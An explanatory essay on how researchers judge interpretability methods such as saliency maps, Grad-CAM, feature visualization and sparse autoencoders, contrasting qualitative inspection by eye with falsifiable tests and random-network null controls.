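# Visual Appeal and Researcher Judgment in the Choice of Interpretability Methods

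## What interpretability methods show and how their output can be judged

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. This requires study because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Many interpretability methods produce something to look at, such as a heatmap laid over a photograph, a synthetic image, or a list of text snippets with a label.

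Researchers have no correct answers to check explanations against, as they do for a network's classifications of photographs. They don't know beforehand which pixels a trained network relied on or what one of its internal units stands for, so they can compare an explanation with little except their expectation of what the network ought to be doing. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) had "no ground truth" for testing their new method of cleaning up heatmaps, so they judged the maps by eye, partly on whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation across the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it." They thought this was a reasonable first test, but too vague for comparing methods or predicting where else a method would work.

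### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. A single position in a layer is called a unit, or neuron. An image classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

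Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every activation in a neural network and silence or stimulate any neuron. The activations are hard to interpret because there are millions or billions of them and nothing indicates what each one means.

Many methods start from the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which a class score would change if that pixel changed slightly and all the others stayed the same.

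### Heatmaps

A saliency map is an image that marks how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. The basic method comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and shows its absolute value as brightness. For color images, it uses the largest absolute value among the color channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

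Suppose a model computes a class score from two pixels as f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is (3, −2), so raising the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. With the signs dropped, such a map shows 3 and 2. A viewer can tell that both pixels affect the score and that the first affects it more, but not that raising the second lowers it.

This model is linear, so its gradient is the same for every input. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at an image describes only how the score responds to very small changes to that image. Smilkov and colleagues mention one consequence, called saturation, in which a feature matters a great deal but has a tiny derivative because the score has already leveled off.

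Even the two-pixel model has more than one correct map. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, distinguish the gradient from the gradient multiplied by the input. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the score is 3 − 8 = −5. The first pixel has the larger gradient in magnitude (3 against 2), but the second contributes more to this score (−8 against 3). Both maps are accurate, but they answer different questions. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), the field has not agreed on which question a saliency map should answer. The paper also distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"

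Grad-CAM, a popular method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on a coarser scale. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, which measured 14 by 14 in common networks of the time. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. Software then stretches the result over the photograph, where it appears as a soft-edged patch of color.

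### Synthetic images, top examples and labels

Heatmaps concern one input at a time, while other methods aim to show what a unit inside the network represents in general. One of these, feature visualization, produces a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static that strongly activates the unit but resembles nothing in the world. Researchers therefore constrain the image by penalizing sharp differences between neighboring pixels, jittering and rotating the image between steps, or using a second model trained on natural pictures. Using a second model gives the most photorealistic images, but it also makes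 it hardest to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the constraint.

A simpler approach is to search a dataset for the top-activating examples, the inputs on which a unit responds most strongly. Researchers can use each approach to check the other. In *Feature Visualization*, one synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. A more varied set of synthetic images suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture, and the dataset examples, which included a spoon with a fur-like color and texture, broadly confirmed this.

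Some units have no single meaning. The same article shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) discusses one proposed explanation, that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. In this literature, a feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for one concept.

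A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It rewrites the activations at one point in a model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a feature direction, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input. Most strengths are zero. SAEs also add a constant offset, which the formula leaves out. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, the technique decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

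Training an SAE minimizes the squared error between the input x and its reconstruction, plus a constant λ times the total of the feature strengths. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give this standard form in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Accurate reconstruction lowers the first term, and using fewer features at lower strengths lowers the second.

Two descriptions rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly. One uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, for a total strength of 7. The other uses the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Training favors the single direction because its total strength is lower. This calculation does not depend on which description matches the quantities the model later uses. Researchers hope that good reconstruction with few features will lead to the model's own features, but for real models they have no list of true features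 to compare with.

A direction also has no name, so people read its top-activating examples and write a label. This is slow when a dictionary is large. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a small Google language model. Researchers now often have a language model write the label from the examples. An automated interpretability score then measures how well a language model, given only the label, can predict where the feature is active.

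### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes, and plausible if it seems convincing to a person. The distinction is older, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for evaluating the two separately and complained that many papers did not specify which one they were measuring. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) strictly defines a faithful saliency map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will meet such a standard on all inputs, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness.

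A saliency map can look like noise and still be faithful to the model. The clearest example is a linear model with random weights, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) work through in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The model's gradient is its list of weights, so its saliency map is white noise, and that map is exactly right. With trained networks, nobody can be as sure that a noisy map is correct. Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or the derivatives fluctuate meaninglessly over tiny changes in the image. SmoothGrad produces a cleaner map by averaging the maps from many noisy copies of an image, but a viewer cannot tell from the result whether the averaging removed error or information.

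Conversely, a tidy map can be wrong, and Grad-CAM's averaging step can produce such a map. In a simple example, a single grid has two cells, both with activation 1, and feeds a final layer whose weights are 2 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower. Only the upper cell affects the score, but Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and marks both cells equally. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each cell's activation by its own weight, giving 2 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower.

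Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a full-size image classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of the image. They permanently set to zero the weights that would carry information from that strip. The classifier's top five guesses still included the right class 87.0% of the time. They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blocked strip. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted large parts of the strip.

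Half of this heatmap is false, although it looks like a good explanation because it highlights two objects of the right class. The network is artificial, so the experiment proves that this error can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Draelos and Carin found that on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and smoother patches than HiResCAM. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM provably highlights only locations the model used.

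Plausibility is nevertheless a common criterion. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with some quantitative evaluation, 68 measured how well their explanations agreed with human ones, more than used any other criterion. When a model is wrong but its explanation is convincing, people can over-trust the model, accepting its output more often than its accuracy warrants.

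### Expectation and prediction

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate it with an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that traces sharp transitions in a picture and involves no model at all. Its output on a photograph of a bird outlines the bird. Someone who expects a classifier to use the bird's shape could take that outline for an explanation of the prediction, and some saliency methods produced strikingly similar pictures. (Several of those also changed little in randomization tests, which run a method on a model with random weights or random training labels to see whether its output changes.)

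The bias can also lead researchers to reject a faithful map. Draelos and Carin mention a model that recognized horses by a copyright watermark. A faithful map for that model would highlight the watermark, and a researcher who expected it to highlight the horse might well blame the interpretability method.

Papers can also mislead readers by cherry-picking, which means showing the cases in which a method looks good without saying how they were chosen. Readers usually cannot detect this, and a method that gives attractive maps for only one photograph in ten can still fill a paper's figures. Smilkov and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing methods on a random sample of 200 images and putting more than 200 examples online.

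Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would exclude any human judgment of quality from faithfulness tests. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This is persuasive for ordinary models, but it does not apply to models with a planted answer, which is a known fact built into the model so that an explanation of it can be marked right or wrong. The blocked strip used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues is an example of a planted answer.

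Doshi-Velez and Kim define forward simulation as a test in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A person who relies only on what the model should do will be wrong when it does something unexpected. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that many explanations reveal the output. For example, LIME, a widely used method, comes with a predicted probability, so a person can copy the answer from it without understanding anything.

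Users' better performance on a practical task is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected the model's computation. This is a flaw if the heatmap is meant to explain the model, but may not be if it is only meant to improve decisions.

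Researchers have proposed three ways to judge an explanation when there is no known correct answer to compare it with. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn trust careful inspection. They argue that in a young field, a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artifact is better evidence than a number whose meaning nobody has established. Adebayo and colleagues are among those who require a method to first pass checks that do not depend on how its output looks, such as randomization tests, planted answers, or ratings by people who do not know which method produced the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for judging an explanation by whether it helps its intended users do their real work better, for example by helping doctors reach more accurate diagnoses.

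## The case for inspection by eye

In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn, who both worked at Anthropic, published their defense of qualitative research, arguing that scientists usually observe things before they learn to measure them. Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, and biologists much later turned that discovery into tools such as white blood cell counts. Chemists knew the spectral lines of the elements long before Niels Bohr used them to work out how electrons orbit an atom. Olah and Jermyn place interpretability at that early stage because researchers still dispute whether "features" are the right concept for describing a network. They worry that people trained in mature fields will trust numbers too soon, though they do not oppose measurement.

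Olah had made a similar case four years earlier in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Circuits project, an attempt to explain an image classifier neuron by neuron. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. At the time, some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks and others by user studies. *Zoom In* instead proposed a standard from natural science, in which researchers treat the network like an organism, make specific claims about it, and try to falsify them. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. Researchers who follow this approach form claims by looking at the network and test them by experiment, though each claim covers only a tiny part of the network.

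They also had a historical reason not to be embarrassed by pictures. The microscope seems to have languished for about fifty years before Hooke's drawings made people take it seriously.

The comparison with biology is still common. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), a study of counting in language models co-authored by Olah, begins with bats, migratory birds and reindeer. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that because networks are deterministic and built by people, they should be easier to understand than organisms. He wants "wild exploratory experiments" to continue alongside more theory.

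### What a summary number hides

Olah and Jermyn illustrate the danger of summary statistics with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of eleven points each that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. In all four, x has a mean of 9 and a variance of 11, y has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.125, the correlation is about 0.816, and the best-fitting line is about y = 3 + 0.5x.

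The plots look nothing alike. The first is a loose cloud around the line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost perfectly on a straight line and one lies far above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same x value, and a single distant point creates the entire correlation. Someone who saw only the statistics would give all four the same description, which would be badly wrong for three of them.

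The quartet supports plotting all the data more than it supports reading a few examples. Each of its scatterplots shows all eleven points, whereas a researcher who reads the twenty snippets on which a feature is most active is still relying on a small summary of a large dataset. As a remedy, Olah and Jermyn favor custom, interactive displays, because standard charts usually require a single number for each condition. They compare these tools to the glassware that early chemists made for themselves.

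*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent tool of this kind. It displays attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. According to the code repository, Anthropic's *headvis*, users see each head's attention patterns and the text that activates it most alongside several numerical scores, so they can inspect a head by eye and check measurements of it in the same place. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

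Olah and Jermyn also criticize papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. Error bars show how precise the measurement is, but not whether the metric tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn's example comes from their own team's work on sparse autoencoders.

### The tanh episode

The standard SAE penalty on total feature strength, called L1, causes shrinkage, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) describes as systematic underestimation of feature activations. In the earlier example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activation (3, 4) exactly at strength 5. With λ = 1, training minimizes (5 − z)² + z, where z is the strength. The minimum is at z = 4.5, so the SAE underestimates the feature by a tenth.

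Jermyn and three colleagues tried to fix this with a different penalty, which they described in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024):

(A/B) tanh(Bz)

A and B are constants. For small z, the penalty is roughly Az, so it discourages weak activations just as L1 does. For large z, it levels off at A/B, so a strong feature adds almost no penalty by growing stronger. In the example, with A = B = 1, the minimum moves to almost exactly 5.

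The team judged the new SAEs by two numbers: how many features were active at a time, and how much of the model's performance survived when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Adjusting the constants and the SAE's architecture did not help, and they put the approach aside.

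The episode is good evidence that two sensible metrics can improve while something researchers care about gets worse. It is weaker evidence that the researchers' judgment by eye was right. "Hard to interpret" is a judgment of plausibility, and the model might really use a direction that is active on a tenth of all text. The team's short, informal note gives no count of the features they read and mentions no blinding. The team also identified the fault by measuring how often features were active, although nobody would have known to check this without the inspection.

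Inspection had given the group a reason to drop one design that used a tanh penalty, but not to rule out the penalty in general. In the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, it recommended a training recipe that again used a tanh penalty, now combined with a function that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. The group did not say whether this fixed the earlier problem.

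### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A physicist can test general relativity against a rival theory of gravity by finding a quantity for which the two predict different values. Olah and Jermyn point out that this works when the right answer is probably among the candidates. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the sun's energy could have compared every known source and still missed nuclear physics. A single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses, but it contains too little information to lead them to a new one.

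*Zoom In* describes neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues were confused by these neurons at first, but now think the neurons help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. A benchmark built from the concepts researchers expected to find would not have included them.

Pictures can also reveal a mistake nobody thought to test for. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, used a classifier to generate images of dumbbells, and the images included a weightlifter's muscular arm. They suggested that every training photograph of a dumbbell might have included an arm. If the test photographs did too, accuracy on them would not have exposed the error.

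In the *Mechanistic Interpretability* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire described "hypothesis-free" research as sitting down with a model, tinkering, and asking what structure is there. His example was a paper on language model features that are not linear. Such findings have changed the questions researchers ask. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that work by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features had exposed a confusion in his team's definition of a linear representation. The definition had combined two claims, that each feature has only one dimension and that features add together and scale in a simple way.

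Critics of inspection can accept all of this, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as someone tests it afterward. The more controversial claim is that inspection alone can sometimes establish that a finding is real.

### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn base that claim on what they call the signal of structure. A researcher notices a detailed pattern that nobody predicted and that is too orderly to be noise. After considering the instrument and everything else involved in the observation, the researcher concludes that none of them could have produced the pattern, so it must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. Olah and Jermyn compare this to an informal significance test. An ordinary test checks a particular hypothesis against chance, but they consider this kind of pattern so unlikely to arise by chance that they see no need for a calculation.

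Hooke's cells are their first example. A lens can distort an image, but it cannot draw row upon row of tiny compartments.

Olah and Jermyn's next example is DeepDream, the popular name for a procedure in *Inceptionism*. It works like feature visualization, but it usually starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer detected there. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird gradually becomes a detailed bird. They argue that random noise could not produce such images and that the structure can only come from the network.

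They also point to the weights between curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these neurons to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the detector's orientation.

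Olah and Jermyn argue that patterns this striking remain convincing even when cherry-picked. Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. This argument holds for claims that something exists, since one cell proves that there are cells, but not for claims about how common something is. A picture of one clear neuron does not show whether most neurons are clear, and *Zoom In* describes neurons with several unrelated meanings as a major obstacle.

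Even for existence claims, the argument depends on how many places a researcher searched and how many patterns would have seemed striking. Suppose the signs of the 25 weights in a grid were coin flips. Any particular arrangement would then have a chance of 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. But if 10,000 arrangements would look meaningful to a viewer who searches 10,000 grids, about three grids will look meaningful by luck. The curve detectors are much more convincing than that, because the first grid determines what the others should look like, and a second grid would match by luck only about once in 34 million tries.

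Using quantitative metrics does not remove this problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even well-designed metrics can validate structure that is no different from a random baseline if researchers never specify what they are trying to estimate.

When patterns are less obvious, researchers have to count how many examples make sense. Anthropic gave a rule of thumb for tables of three-word associations extracted from very small language models. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the associations made sense. Anthropic advised researchers to be suspicious if fewer than about 10% do, because they may be "interpreting" patterns that aren't there.

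### Other sources of structure

The weakest step is the claim that nothing else could have produced the pattern. A researcher would have to think of every alternative source to be sure of that, and Olah and Jermyn's own argument about the sun implies that people in a young field will miss some. Researchers who cannot list all the hypotheses about a network probably cannot list all the ways their methods create patterns either.

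Olah and Jermyn recognize part of the problem. They exclude certain saliency maps from the argument because most of the striking structure in them comes from the original photograph. Such a map may still be informative, but a researcher needs some other argument or experiment to show that it is. They give the same warning about any result that involves both a network and an input.

DeepDream shows that the network learned something about how buildings look, though not how it uses this when it classifies a photograph. The starting photograph does influence the result. Mordvintsev and colleagues observed that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appear among leaves. But buildings still appeared when they started some images from random noise. The method is another possible source, because their images of single classes, like other feature visualizations, needed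 a constraint such as a correlation between neighboring pixels. Such a constraint can make an image smoother, but it contains no information about pagodas.

The curve detector weights are the strongest of the modern examples because they involve no photograph. Olah and colleagues did multiply two sets of weights together and ignore a nonlinear step between them, so the picture only approximates what the network computes. But that shortcut seems unlikely to produce curves that rotate with the detectors.

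Inspection by eye is less reliable for SAE features, because a display of top-activating text combines the language model, the SAE and human-written sentences, which have plenty of structure of their own. Researchers have even found readable SAE features in networks with random weights. Olah and Jermyn's caution about saliency maps therefore seems to apply to much of what researchers now look at in language models.

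The same question arises for the shapes that Goodfire described in May 2026. In the activations of neural networks, the days of the week form circles, and colors are arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. A circle is striking, but it may only reflect the cyclic order of the days in the text the model reads, so the shape alone cannot show whether the model uses it. Changing the activations can provide better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose work Goodfire published the same day, moved activations along curved paths of this kind and changed the models' behavior more cleanly than the usual straight-line method did.

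Researchers can also misunderstand a real structure. Olah and colleagues give the example of Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 correctly described the cell as the basic unit of living things but believed that cells form as crystals do. They did not rely on appearance alone for their own curve detectors. They checked synthetic images and the photographs that activated the neurons most, drew test curves, and rotated photographs to see whether the next detector in the family responded instead. They also examined how earlier neurons feed the detectors and how later neurons use them. They then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their explanation, and its neurons behaved much like the originals. They concede that the originals might still respond to something else in rare cases.

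## The case for controls that do not depend on appearance

Olah and colleagues tested their account of curve detectors in ways that could have proved it wrong. Critics of inspection regard every explanation as a hypothesis about the network and want it tested in the same way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and single examples, and that this had already produced "illusory progress." In their view, researchers often assumed without checking that a method reflects meaningful properties of the model and that the examples they showed were typical.

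Leavitt and Morcos use a bell curve to show how intuition can mislead. In one or two dimensions, most samples fall near the center, but in many dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell far from it. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical sample is about 32 standard deviations from the center, give or take about one. They borrow an example from Huszár to show how this can spoil a feature visualization. If a neuron responds to images of random static, a method that searches for its ideal input may produce a flat gray square, which sits at the center of the distribution and looks nothing like static.

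A neuron with an obvious meaning can also be unimportant. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text. Donnelly and Roegiest later switched it off, and the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks largely did not need such neurons, and some performed better with less selectivity. The evidence is mixed, because Dalvi and colleagues found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

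Leavitt and Morcos still call intuition essential, and they prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if all else is equal. But they want researchers to question their "wow" reaction and to be most skeptical of the pictures that feel most convincing.

### Claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos illustrate falsifiability by improving a vague claim in steps. The first version is that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function. Nobody can test this, because nobody can say what a network would be like if it were false. A slightly better version is that if selectivity matters, researchers will find selective neurons. This prediction can fail, but finding such neurons would be weak evidence that selectivity matters, because some might appear by chance and others might have no effect on the output.

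A claim about cause and effect is stronger. If a network needs selective neurons to reach its best accuracy, switching them off should lower its accuracy. In the version that Leavitt and Morcos rate as strong, switching off neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. That version also includes an alternative hypothesis. If the network instead represents curves as directions spread across many neurons, removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

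This ranking explains much of the disagreement with Olah and Jermyn. Their argument from striking structure works best for existence claims, which Leavitt and Morcos consider weak. By Leavitt and Morcos's standard, the curve circuit that Olah and colleagues built by hand is better evidence than the striking picture of the original weights.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a change in signal. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a change that large less than once in 1,000 tests.

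Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With so many tests, about eight should pass by chance. When the team corrected for multiple comparisons, which means requiring stronger evidence from each test when there are many, no active voxels remained. In a journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant papers *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had not made such a correction.

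The study's own figure has since distorted its message. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Go Figure* that people often cite the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its lesson was only that researchers should correct their statistics. The salmon paper's only figure shows the active voxels before correction. The empty result after correction appears only in the text, and many readers seem to miss it.

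*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the dead salmon fMRI study into a test for interpretability methods. Researchers run their whole analysis on a system that they know lacks the relevant mechanism, and check whether the analysis still produces an explanation. A network with random weights is a convenient test case because it has learned nothing. The paper lists reports of saliency maps, SAEs, circuit discovery and several other methods producing plausible results on random networks.

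Its own demonstration uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with all its weights randomized. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The analysis averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, extracted the main directions along which these averages varied, and checked whether position along each direction correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, also did better than guessing.

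### Why correcting for chance is not enough

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Estimation error means a result depends on the particular sample, the random seed, or the number of tests. The scattered correlations in the random BERT are an example, and the correction that eliminated the salmon's active voxels should eliminate them too.

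The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it need not be a fluke. Random weights scramble sentences consistently, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb," and a probe can learn the difference. Collecting more reviews would only make this result more certain. But the experiment measured only whether a probe could predict sentiment from the activations, so it is a mistake to conclude that the network itself computed the sentiment.

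To catch it, researchers need a null model, a version of the system that lacks the mechanism they claim to have found. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, the paper compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 copies that had fresh random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Beating guessing was therefore no evidence that training had taught BERT anything about sentiment. The experiment does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment, however, since the later layers trended upward relative to the random copies.

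If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if seven of 100 do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, provided that none of them scores as high as the trained one.

Some findings hold up under such controls. Another experiment in the paper kept the word embeddings of a small language model, the vectors it starts with, and randomized the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random versions, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

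*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) screened 141 hypotheses about the internal geometry of models trained on biological data. At least 15 showed large effects that vanished under strict null controls. One line of work had produced positive results in all 24 comparisons, but the effect did not survive the controls in any of six splits of the data.

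### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation can pass a comparison with a random network and still be wrong. This can happen through misspecification, where every explanation the method allows fits poorly and the method returns the best of them anyway. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a method that allows only single directions will still return one, even though a line cannot capture the circular order. Researchers can reveal this problem by reporting how much error the best explanation leaves.

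According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deepest problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A common test of a circuit switches off everything outside it and checks whether the output stays the same. A circuit with only A passes this test, as does one with only B or one with both.

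A further experiment can distinguish the three circuits. When X is set to 0 and B is forced to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the A-only explanation predicts 0. Forcing A to 1 rules out the B-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help to choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable, and comparing the circuits with random networks does not help because all three have the same score.

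In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations of a tiny network. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them perfectly onto the network, including at least one for each algorithm. In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

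Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so an explanation of this network has few chances to fail. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, though explanations of large language models might still be less ambiguous. They point out that having a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

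*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when experiments can settle a claim about mechanism. It compares the real network with the most similar network for which the claim would be false, and measures the information, D, that each trial gives for telling the two apart. Keeping the risk of a false claim below α takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, or about 30 when α = 0.05 and D = 0.1. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough, and researchers need a different kind of experiment.

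### What controls require and what they miss

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers first state which behavior they are explaining, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They should then test the result against a null model and report their uncertainty, for instance by repeating the analysis with other seeds and datasets. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them. Much of this takes little compute, since shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer requires no retraining.

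A stated question also helps when studies conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines for auditing such work, including null baselines, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

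The salmon paper acknowledges that beating a random network is "a low bar" and that researchers could still choose a question that favors their preferred explanation. It recommends only that they disclose the choice. It also exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which removes part of the conflict with Olah and Jermyn.

Their point about unknown hypotheses still applies, because a null model tests only the alternatives that someone has thought of. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers chose a finite set of null models, and that passing them did not guarantee a finding would survive others. A null test also needs a score to compare, and the tanh episode showed that sensible scores can fail to measure what researchers care about.

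This objection limits what passing a control can prove, but failing one is still evidence against the method. If a method gives the same result for a random network as for a trained one, researchers can conclude, without listing every alternative explanation, that the result does not depend on what the trained network learned.

### Interpretation as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Benchmarks measure a model's outputs, and Lee and colleagues think interpretability could also evaluate how the model arrives at them, which might expose faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. To be used this way, they argue, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, hold up across runs and inputs, and predict what the model will do under new conditions.

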